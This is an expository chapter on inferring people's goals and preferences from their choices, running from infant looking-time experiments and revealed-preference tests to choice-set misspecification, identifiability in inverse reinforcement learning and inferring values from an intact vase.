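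*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants make this inference. Eighty ten-month-olds watched an animated agent face obstacles on the way to two targets, shown one at a time. For one target, the agent overcame a small obstacle but turned back from a medium one. For the other, it overcame the medium obstacle but turned back from a large one. Then both targets appeared together, equally far from the agent and with nothing in the way, and the agent approached one of them.

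If overcoming the three obstacles takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, a perfectly rational agent values the first target at between 1 and 2 units and the second at between 2 and 3. If the infants had seen the agent overcome a small obstacle for one target and a medium one for the other, but had not seen it refuse any, the agent could have valued both at 5.

| Obstacle | Infants | Mean looking time when the agent chose the lower-value target | Mean looking time when it chose the higher-value target |
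|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to jump over | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps to climb | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps to jump across | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In every experiment, infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had been willing to make less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues had the agent approach each target equally often, so infants could not have relied on frequency. Simpler physical cues explain the results of some of the experiments but not all three. For example, an infant who thought that agents climb higher for things they like could not have predicted the agent's choice in the experiment with gaps, because all the jumps were the same height.

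The effects were moderate and looking times varied a lot between infants, but the three experiments gave consistent results, and Liu and colleagues had preregistered the prediction for the third. The experiments tested only physical effort, so it is unknown whether infants treat risk or mental effort in the same way.

These results also bear on whether infants can infer a preference when an agent approaches a lone object. The infants in Liu and colleagues' experiments never saw the agent choose between the two targets before the test, but they did see it turn back, which made it obvious that it could stay away. An infant who watches a box slide up to the only object on a stage has much less reason to think the box had that option.

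### Choosing and picking

Sometimes the alternatives do not differ in any way that matters to the agent, however finely the observer describes them. In their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called selecting one of these alternatives *picking*. They reserved *choosing* for selections "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives, a phrase Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*.

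In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of being offered a bowl of identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a reason to take a candy, but no reason to take any particular one. Similarly, a guest who wants tea and has two identical corridors to the kitchen chooses to get up but picks the left corridor, since the guest has no reason to prefer it to the right.

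Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking need not be trivial. A choice is a pick when the reasons for the options are evenly balanced, which can happen even when a great deal is at stake. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. Someone watching may be unable to tell any of these apart except the coin toss, because they can all produce the same action, such as a left turn.

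Repeated choices can make chance an unlikely explanation, but they may not show which other explanation is right. Suppose the guest turns left on twenty afternoons in a row. If she chose afresh each time with equal probability, this would happen about once in a million times, so she almost certainly isn't choosing that way. She may prefer the left corridor, perhaps because of the light. She may have picked it on the first day and formed a habit. Or her chair may face left, and she goes whichever way she is facing. All three explanations predict twenty left turns, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

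Choices are easier to interpret when they vary. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) propose a method for inferring all of a person's best options from repeated choices. Roughly, the method treats options the person chooses often enough as equally good, and those chosen only rarely as mistakes. This works for people who vary their choices, but a guest who has no preference between the two corridors and always goes left would appear to strictly prefer the left one.

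### Adding a small bonus

Economists need to distinguish indifference from preference because treating picks as preferences can lead to bad decisions. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, imagines an island whose only pizza maker wants to make just one kind of pizza. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese would suit everyone. But if 40 per cent happen to pick vegetarian, 35 per cent ham and 25 per cent four-cheese, the pizza maker may keep only the vegetarian and disappoint half the island.

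The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a test for indifference in 1954, in which an observer adds a small amount of money to the option the person didn't take. If she was indifferent, any bonus, however small, should make her switch, but if she strictly preferred the option she took, a small enough bonus should not change her choice. For the guest who always turns left, an observer could leave a coin in the right-hand corridor and see whether the guest turns right.

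Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (2006) turned Savage's suggestion into a theorem. An observer can recover the agent's tastes from her choices if she always takes an option she strictly prefers, if small changes to an option do not abruptly change how much she likes it, and if every option could be slightly improved. Indifference then appears as a sudden jump in her behaviour when the bonus rises above zero.

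That jump disappears if the agent is noisy. Under the softmax rule with the consistency parameter at 1, a bonus worth 0.1 makes an indifferent guest take the right-hand corridor 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. An observer would need to watch roughly 3,000 walks to detect this reliably. A larger bonus is easier to detect, but it also sways people who mildly prefer the left.

Bouacida's experiment used two conditions to deal with this problem. The 214 participants could select as many as they liked of four paid tasks, such as addition or spell-checking, and the experimenter then drew one of their selections at random. In one condition, they earned a bonus of up to one cent that grew with the number of tasks they selected. This gave them a reason to include every task they liked equally, but it may also have tempted them to include a slightly worse one. The other condition had no bonus,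 so they might leave out equally good tasks. If a person selected the same tasks in both conditions, those were the best ones for that person.

The two selections matched throughout for only 18 per cent of participants, and Bouacida could set limits on the best tasks for another 40 per cent. Still, more than half of all selections contained more than one task. Participants were indifferent less often when they had more information about the tasks, so some of the apparent indifference may have been uncertainty about them.

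*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used a small cost instead of a bonus. Participants went through 50 menus of gift cards and marked every option they would be happy with. The experimenter then drew one menu, and participants made a final choice from it. Anyone who chose something they had not marked lost some of their cash. Anyone who had marked everything received an option at random, which discourages people from marking an option they like less, since they might end up with it.

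Of 138 participants, 100 chose consistently enough for Gerasimou to estimate a ranking, and 83 per cent of these rankings contained at least one tie. Some people may have had more ties than they reported, because an indifferent person loses nothing by marking only one option. Gerasimou left out three other participants who had marked everything on every menu, since their choices were uninformative.

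None of these tests separates a habit from a preference well. A guest who turns left without thinking may walk past the coin on the right, and Savage's test would then count her habit as a strict preference. An observer who suspects she goes left for the paintings could move them to the right-hand corridor. If she follows them, they were probably the reason. If she keeps turning left, she may have a habit, or she may like something else about the left-hand corridor.

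## What the agent believed its alternatives were

An observer who leaves a coin in the right-hand corridor will learn nothing from it if the guest doesn't know the coin is there. She chooses among the actions she thinks she has, based on the outcomes she expects from them, so the observer should compare those actions and expected outcomes. Until now the guest has known where the corridors lead, so her expectations have matched the facts.

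To allow for mistakes, the observer replaces the actual outcome of each action with the outcomes the agent expects. Let $b(o \mid a)$ be the probability she gives to outcome $o$ if she takes action $a$. Then

$$u_{g,b}(a) = \sum_o b(o \mid a)\,v_g(o) - c(a)$$

The choice rule and Bayes' rule work as before.

### Two mistakes about the corridors

Suppose both corridors lead to the kitchen, but the guest believes that the right-hand one leads to the library. The values are the same as in the earlier examples, and she has to leave the sitting room. She turns left with probability 0.953 if she wants tea and 0.047 if she wants a book, just as she would if the library were there. Seeing her turn left therefore raises the observer's probability that she wants tea from 0.50 to 0.953, even though she would have reached the kitchen either way. If she turns right, she also arrives in the kitchen, but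 the observer should be just as confident that she wanted a book.

She could also make the opposite mistake and think both corridors lead to the kitchen when the right-hand one leads to the library. She would then turn left half the time whatever she wanted, so her left turn would not be evidence of her goal.

| Where the corridors lead | Where she thinks they lead | Posterior for tea after a left turn |
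|---|---|---|
| Both to the kitchen | Both to the kitchen | 0.50 |
| Both to the kitchen | Left to the kitchen, right to the library | 0.953 |
| Left to the kitchen, right to the library | Left to the kitchen, right to the library | 0.953 |
| Left to the kitchen, right to the library | Both to the kitchen | 0.50 |

Usually the observer doesn't know for certain what she believes. Say both corridors lead to the kitchen, and the observer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she knows this and a 5 per cent chance that she thinks the right one leads to the library. The probability of a left turn is then

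$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.953 = 0.523$$

if she wants tea, and 0.477 if she wants a book. The posterior for tea is about 0.52. This is one reason to call a choice between actions with the same outcome *almost* no evidence, since an observer can rarely rule out that the agent thought the outcomes differed.

The small shift depends on one mistake being more likely than the opposite mistake. If she is just as likely to think that the library is on the left and the kitchen on the right, the two possibilities cancel and the posterior returns to 0.50.

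Repeated walks can make the shift larger. A guest who wants tea and wrongly thinks the library is on the right will usually go left, so she may never discover her mistake. Five left turns in a row would raise the posterior for tea to 0.70. But if the observer allows a 10 per cent chance that she always uses the same corridor out of habit, with left and right equally likely, the posterior is only 0.59.

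### Inferring beliefs and desires together

When the observer knows neither what the agent wants nor what she believes, both have to come from the same behaviour. The observer considers every combination of a goal $g$ and a belief $b$:

$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g, b)\,P(g)\,P(b)$$

(This assumes that, before the choice, her goal and her belief are independent.) Suppose the guest has been told that one corridor leads to the kitchen and the other to the library, and the observer has no idea which way round she remembers it. All four combinations start at 0.25. After she turns left, they are:

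| | She thinks the kitchen is on the left | She thinks the library is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 0.476 | 0.024 |
| She wants a book | 0.024 | 0.476 |

The probability that she wants tea is still 0.50, and so is the probability that she thinks the kitchen is on the left. The observer has learned only that her goal and her belief probably go together: either she wants tea and thinks the kitchen is on the left, or she wants a book and thinks the library is. One choice can't separate these explanations because they predict it equally well. (A similar problem arises between what an agent wants and how well it plans.)

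Learning more about either her goal or her belief helps the observer infer the other. If the observer finds out that she thinks the kitchen is on the left, the probability that she wants tea jumps to 0.953. Her next action may also be enough to infer her goal. If she reaches the kitchen and puts the kettle on, she probably wanted tea. If she looks round the kitchen and goes back the way she came, she probably wanted a book.

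An agent may also be wrong about what she will enjoy. A guest who has never tasted smoked tea might walk to the kitchen for some, take one sip and leave the rest. Her walk was good evidence that she wanted the tea, but an observer shouldn't expect her to choose it again.

### The truck that wasn't there

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people make this kind of joint inference. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

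Sixteen participants watched animations like this. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though the Mexican truck was unavailable. They also judged that he had expected to find it behind the building.

If he had known what was parked there, walking round and back would have been a waste of effort whichever food he preferred. The walk makes sense if he hoped to find something he liked better than Korean food. He can't have been hoping for the Lebanese truck, because he found it and left, so he was probably hoping for the Mexican one.

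In Baker and colleagues' model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and then plans an efficient route, with softmax noise. They compared the predictions of this model and three simpler ones with people's average judgements in 73 scenarios.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desires | Correlation with judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
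| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are was bound to predict people's judgements of his beliefs poorly, but it was also worse than the full model at predicting what people thought he wanted. The rule based on movement predicted the belief judgements roughly as well as the full model. However, it had ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, while people's judgements varied more smoothly.

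The 73 scenarios also provide less evidence about desires than 73 independent tests would, because they came in seven types and people's judgements of what the student wanted hardly changed within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with these judgements (0.07). The correlation for beliefs was 0.28, so the model captured some of the differences in belief judgements within a type.

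The judgements also depended on what the student had rejected. When the far spot was empty and he walked back, people could not tell whether he had hoped for the Lebanese or the Mexican truck, because he had rejected neither. When he went straight to the Korean truck, they could not clearly rank the other two.

In a second experiment, participants learned what the agent wanted and had to work out what he had seen. He liked the Afghan food cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian. One cart stood in the north, one in the west and one in the east, but participants didn't know which was where. The north and west carts could be closed. In one animation, the agent saw the north cart, walked until he could see the west one, and then returned to the north.

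Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The agent would have stayed in the north if he had found the Afghan cart open there, and he would have gone on to look in the east if he had still hoped to find it, so it must have been in the west and closed. Across 19 animations, the full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which the agent already knew where everything was. Because participants knew the agent's desires, they could infer both his beliefs and facts about the world that they could not see.

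### Objects that only the infant can see

Infants who see an agent approach a lone object don't reliably expect it to choose that object over another one later. Several experiments have tested whether infants infer a preference when there are two objects but the agent can see only one. Infants should infer one if they consider the alternatives they themselves can see, but not if they consider only the agent's alternatives.

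In 2007, Luo and Baillargeon reported that 12.5-month-olds did not infer a preference from an agent's repeated reaches when a screen hid the second object from her. Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 6-month-olds, who took the agent's reaches as a sign of preference only when she could detect both objects.

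A screen might also affect infants in other ways, for example by making the second object look hard to reach. *Can 5-month-old infants consider the perspective of a novel eyeless agent?* (2022) controls for this. Sixty-four infants watched an eyeless agent keep approaching object A while a screen stood between the agent and object B. The infants could always see both objects. They treated the approaches as showing a preference for A only when B stuck out above the screen. The screen was there in both conditions, so the obstacle alone cannot explain the difference.

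A simpler explanation might still work for the younger infants. *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* concerns the theory that young infants mainly remember what other people are attending to. In its experiment, eight-month-olds expected an object to be where another person had seen it, even when they had seen it somewhere else themselves, but twelve-month-olds did not. If five- and six-month-olds barely remember an object that the agent can't see, they are in much the same position as infants who saw only one object, and need not be working out what the agent knows. This would not explain the results with 12.5-month-olds as easily.

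### Agents who misjudge themselves

An agent can know where everything is and still be wrong about what she will do when she gets there. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Because this person smokes so regularly, an observer who treats all mistakes as random noise would conclude that they want to smoke. The observer might predict their behaviour well without knowing what they value.

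Their model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth its full value divided by, for example, $1 + d$. Under this rule, $100 now is better than $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more today than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). Someone who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore change their mind on the thirtieth day.

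Evans and colleagues use a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes one of the donut stores, and stops there instead. They call her *naive* because she believes the short route will get her to the cafe and doesn't foresee that the donuts will tempt her once she is close. Beth, whom they call *sophisticated*, expects that on the short route she would give in and never reach the cafe, so she goes the long way round and eats at the cafe.

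If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, then settled for the cafe when she found it closed. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the two routes without telling them whether the agent knew what was open. People cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. When another 120 people were told that the agent had accurate knowledge and had gone to the cafe before, they rated the explanations involving temptation highest.

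In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54 per cent from an even split. But if people had assumed that the agent preferred whatever it chose most often, nearly all of them would have said donuts.

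### Alternatives the agent never considered

People also miss options because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches through possible plans until it uses up a limited budget. The agent then carries out the start of the most promising plan it has found and searches again. An observer should not treat a plan as a rejected alternative if the agent's search never reached it.

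This matters most when a mistake can't be undone. In one puzzle, an agent wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent unlocks the first of two doors in front of a red gem without first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) reports how people interpreted this puzzle and others like it. The analysis included 18 of the 20 participants. As soon as the agent unlocked the first door, they recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The standard softmax model, which assumes that the agent has worked out all the consequences, assigned more probability to a yellow gem, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Ramírez and Geffner's method has a similar problem, since it compares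 the costs of plans that reach each goal, and no plan could reach the red gem any more.

In another experiment, an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacked "paer", and people realised which word it intended. The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there. However, the model did quite well when a planning mistake in the block puzzles took only one or two moves to correct, since random noise can explain a short detour. The experimenters designed these sequences to contain particular kinds of mistake, so the results show that people can allow for such mistakes when they are fairly obvious, but not how often they do so in everyday life.

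### When a learner assumes the wrong choice set

A machine that learns preferences from behaviour has to make assumptions about what people could have done, and these may be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices its flashy wrapper and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrappers, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

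Some errors of this kind don't affect the inference. Suppose the guest has to leave the sitting room, but the observer wrongly thinks she could have stayed in her chair. If the left corridor leads to the kitchen and the right one to the library, her left turn still favours tea over a book by 20 to 1, because adding the option to stay lowers the probability of a left turn by the same proportion whether she wants tea or a book. But if both corridors lead to the kitchen, the same error raises the posterior probability that she wants tea from 0.50 to 0.69, because the observer thinks she chose to get up.

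Freedman and colleagues studied these errors in simulations. A simulated person showed a learner the best available route across a grid containing lava, and the learner inferred how much the person minded lava and long routes. The set of routes the learner assumed the person had could leave out real options, include routes the person didn't have, or both. It also mattered whether the person could take the best route in either set.

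*Regret* measures how much worse the learner's resulting behaviour was than it would have been with the correct choice set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption may happen to make the learner more confident in a correct conclusion. Each row below averages 24 cases.

| The learner's error | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
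| Adds routes the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did not noticeably change what the learner did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. This average would probably be quite different with another 24 cases.

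When the person would choose the same route from set X as from set Y, mistaking X for Y and mistaking Y for X change the learner's performance by equal and opposite amounts, which is why the first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. This result is narrow because real errors are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, and if a learner makes only one of the mistakes, the other can't offset it.

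In the worst errors, the learner infers the opposite of the person's real preference. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumes that all the other available routes were shorter and had less lava. It concludes that the person likes lava and wants to take as long as possible, although they dislike both lava and long routes. This reversal can happen only if the person chose the worst option in the set the learner assumes.

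If the learner instead assumes a set containing both of the person's routes and some others, it correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. But it still concludes that the person likes long routes, because the set also contains shorter routes with the same amount of lava.

A natural assumption can cause this kind of problem. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square called the "goal", while the learner treated that square as one feature among several. The only route that avoided the lava did not end there, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner drew the wrong conclusion because it assumed the person had rejected the lava-free route, when the person had never considered it.

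Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large choice set, because it is more likely to contain options worse than the one the person chose, which prevents a complete reversal. *I Know What You Meant* recommends assuming a small one. Its robots compare what a person did only with similar or simpler alternatives, and it proves that underestimating the choice set has a better worst case than overestimating it.

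Both approaches try to avoid the harm from options the person never had, the large set by diluting them with worse options and the small set by leaving them out. The small set seems safer when a mistake would do serious harm. If the learner assumes that the person had no alternative at all, it learns nothing from the choice and keeps its prior. But it will then also ignore real choices, such as a guest turning away from a library she knew was there.

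## Learning a reward function from behaviour

It may be impossible to infer what a person values from a single choice, even for an observer who knows exactly which options she had and what she believed about them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a long course of behaviour instead, but the extra observations help only if some steps gave her a choice between different outcomes.

The environment is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, such as the rooms of a house, and a set of *actions*, such as the doors the guest can leave by. The *transitions* give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function assigns a number $r(s, a)$ to each action in each state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 3 two steps away is now worth $0.9^2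 \times 3 = 2.43$. The guest's *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes each action in each state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates two problems. The learner first has to estimate the policy, which it can do by counting how often the guest uses each door. It then has to infer the reward function from the policy, because copying the policy would not be enough if the house later changed. Enough observations solve the first problem, so the interesting question is what a learner could infer if it already knew the policy perfectly.

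### One reward function that fits every behaviour

A reward function that gives the same number $r$ everywhere is the extreme case of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified in 2000. Whatever the guest does, her total discounted reward is $r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = r/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal. A learner that looks only for a reward function that makes her behaviour optimal can therefore always choose this one, which implies that she has no preferences.

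The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions of this kind silly. Ng and Russell avoided them by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the others. This gives a more useful answer, but the preference for a clear separation comes from the learner, not the data.

The softmax rule gives a more convincing reason to reject the constant reward. Under that rule, a guest who gets the same reward everywhere uses each door equally often. If she goes to the kitchen 94 times in 100, the learner can conclude that her reward is not constant.

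### One behaviour that fits every reward function

If only states carry reward and the agent's actions don't affect which states follow, every reward function predicts the same behaviour.

Suppose a house has three rooms with two doors each, and the guest has to keep moving. Both doors of the sitting room lead to the kitchen, both doors of the kitchen lead to the library, and both doors of the library lead back to the sitting room. Being in the three rooms gives her rewards $r_S$, $r_K$ and $r_L$, which can be any numbers. Let $V(s)$ be the long-run value of being in room $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ the long-run value of leaving it by door $a$. Then

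$$Q(S, \text{left}) = r_S + \gamma V(K) = Q(S, \text{right})$$
$$Q(K, \text{left}) = r_K + \gamma V(L) = Q(K, \text{right})$$
$$Q(L, \text{left}) = r_L + \gamma V(S) = Q(L, \text{right})$$

For any $r_S$, $r_K$ and $r_L$, the two doors in every room have equal value, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of one half. A record of $n$ steps therefore has probability $(1/2)^n$ under every reward function, and the likelihood ratio between any two reward functions is 1, however large $n$ is.

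The guest may still care a great deal about the rooms, even though she can't do anything to get more reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a guest in the sitting room who gets 3 for each visit to the kitchen has about 10 units of discounted reward ahead of her, while one who gets 3 for each visit to the library instead has about 9.

The proof needs both conditions. If some doors had their own reward, as the corridor with the paintings does, the learner could learn about that reward but still not about the rooms. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh shows the same cancellation for perfectly rational agents. A state's own reward is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so only the comparison between next states affects the choice.

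### What behaviour does reveal

In most houses, the doors do lead to different places. The standard way to extend the softmax rule to sequences is the *maximum-entropy* model, in which the agent applies the rule to long-run values:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]}$$

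Comparing two actions in the same state removes $V(s)$ and leaves

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the learner knows $\beta$, it can calculate how much better one action is than another in the long run. A guest with $\beta = 1$ who turns left with probability 0.937 values the left turn 2.7 more than the right. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends only on these differences.

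A perfectly rational guest would reveal even less, because she would always turn left, whether she valued it 2.7 more or 0.01 more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find a similar pattern when people compare two stretches of behaviour and say which is better. If their errors follow the softmax rule, the frequency of the errors shows how close the two were in value, so noisy judgements are more informative than perfect ones. This inference requires unlimited data and errors that follow the rule exactly, and real people are unlikely to supply either.

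### The kitchen or the left-hand corridor

Long-run differences are not enough to fix the reward function. Rearranging the equations gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The learner knows the policy and the transitions but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be any function of the state, and that each $V$ gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function contains $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

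Moving from one of these reward functions to another is called *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and let

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the long-run value of every action in state $s$, so the differences in value between actions stay the same, and so does the policy.

For example, suppose the left corridor leads to the kitchen, the right one leads to the library, and every door in those two rooms leads back to the sitting room. One explanation of the guest's behaviour is that she values being in the kitchen at 3 and everything else at 0. Setting $\Phi$ to 3 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere gives another, in which she values being in the kitchen at 0 and walking down the left corridor at 2.7. The learner cannot tell whether she likes the kitchen or the corridor, because she never gets one without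 the other.

The learner could rule out the second explanation by assuming that only rooms carry reward. Two states are *linked* if the agent can move to either one from some state. Cao and colleagues show that, when actions are deterministic, this assumption lets the learner recover the rewards of all the states, up to a constant, if and only if a chain of links joins them all.

In this house, the kitchen and the library are linked, so the learner can compare them. The sitting room is not linked to either, because the guest never has to choose between it and another room. Raising the sitting room's reward by 0.9 and lowering the other two by 1 would not change her behaviour. If she could also stay in her chair, all three rooms would be linked. In the house where both doors of every room lead to the same place, no two rooms are linked.

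### A second house

If reward can depend on the action as well as the state, an agent's behaviour in one environment is never enough to determine its reward function. Cao and colleagues show that adding a second environment may be enough, if the agent has the same reward function in both but the transitions or the discount factor differ. Both policies must then fit a single reward function, which gives one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. If the actions' effects are varied enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant.

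The two explanations of the guest's choice make different predictions when the corridors swap ends or when she becomes less patient. The table gives the probability that she takes the left corridor, with $\beta = 1$.

| Environment | She likes the kitchen | She likes the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the kitchen, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Left to the kitchen, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 0.94 |
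| Left to the library, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.06 | 0.94 |

An impatient guest cares less about the kitchen because she has to wait for it, while she enjoys the corridor immediately. The swap is much better evidence, and arranging it is also easier than finding two people with the same tastes who differ only in patience.

The learner still cannot tell from the swap how the guest values the sitting room, because the guest has to return there in both versions of the house. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this ambiguity: if shaping can produce the same altered reward function in both environments, observing both will not rule that function out. Observing the guest in two houses where no door makes any difference is therefore hardly better than observing her in one. Even when the equations have a unique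 solution, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward if the two environments are very similar.

### When the ambiguity matters

Recent work has mostly confirmed and extended this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it partly to econometrics and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of states and actions, where the learner also cannot identify rewards on paths that the agent has no chance of taking.

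One way to narrow the candidates is to assume that the true reward function has a simple structure, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Such an assumption can select a single answer, but that answer may be wrong. For example, a learner that minimised the number of non-zero rewards would infer that the guest likes the left corridor, because that requires only one non-zero reward, whereas liking the kitchen requires one for each door she might use there.

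Another response is to accept the ambiguity and check whether it affects what the learner will do. Skalse and colleagues compare the reward functions that fit the data with those that would serve the learner's purpose equally well. If a robot only has to choose the best actions in the same house, with the same transitions, it makes no difference whether it thinks the guest likes the kitchen or the corridor. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach with several agents. Recovering the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible in that setting, so the paper looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses.

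The robot's learned reward function can fail when the house changes. Skalse and colleagues allow rewards to depend on both the action and where it leads. If the left corridor always leads to the kitchen, the reward for taking it and arriving in the library never applies, so any value fits the data. The robot needs that value once the corridors swap destinations. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward could be anything wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones. The proof depends on allowing rewards of this form, and a learner with good reason to attach rewards only to rooms would do better.

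Observing behaviour in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments' transitions differ enough, a learned reward function will work in a new environment even when the learner cannot fully identify the reward.

### The unbroken vase

A learner can sometimes infer what people value without seeing them act. Shah and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle and has been told only which door to reach. Alice has been using the room, and the vase is still intact. If she could easily have knocked it over and did not, she probably cares about it.

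For each reward function Alice might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the paths she could have taken that would leave the room as it is now. This total is the likelihood of that reward function. To see how much her alternatives matter, suppose each step reduces Alice's reward by 1, a broken vase reduces it by 4 if she cares about the vase and by nothing if she doesn't, and $\beta$ is 1. She chooses between a path that breaks the vase and one that leaves it intact.

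| The path that breaks the vase | Vase survives if she doesn't care | Vase survives if she cares | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step shorter than the other | 0.27 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| The same length | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Six steps longer | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

An intact vase is good evidence in the first row, where Alice had to take some trouble to avoid it, but almost no evidence in the last row, where she would have had to go well out of her way to break it. If the vase had been in a case she could not open, the ratio would be exactly 1.

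Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms. When the vase was near Alice's path, the robot inferred that she disliked broken vases, so it walked round the vase. In another room, a toy train moved along a track by itself. The robot gave no weight to the train's position, because Alice couldn't influence it, but inferred that she wanted the train unbroken. A simpler robot, which tried to keep everything as it was, immediately broke the train to stop it from moving.

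The method failed when the vase was far from any sensible path between Alice's starting point and her goal. With no evidence that Alice cared about the vase, the robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and then broke the vase, which stood in the robot's path. The robot that avoided change did better here, although it could not do tasks that required change, such as putting a battery in the train.

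When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the distant vase after all, because it considered starting points from which the vase would have been in her way. This worked only because the robot inferred that Alice might have had an opportunity she did not have.

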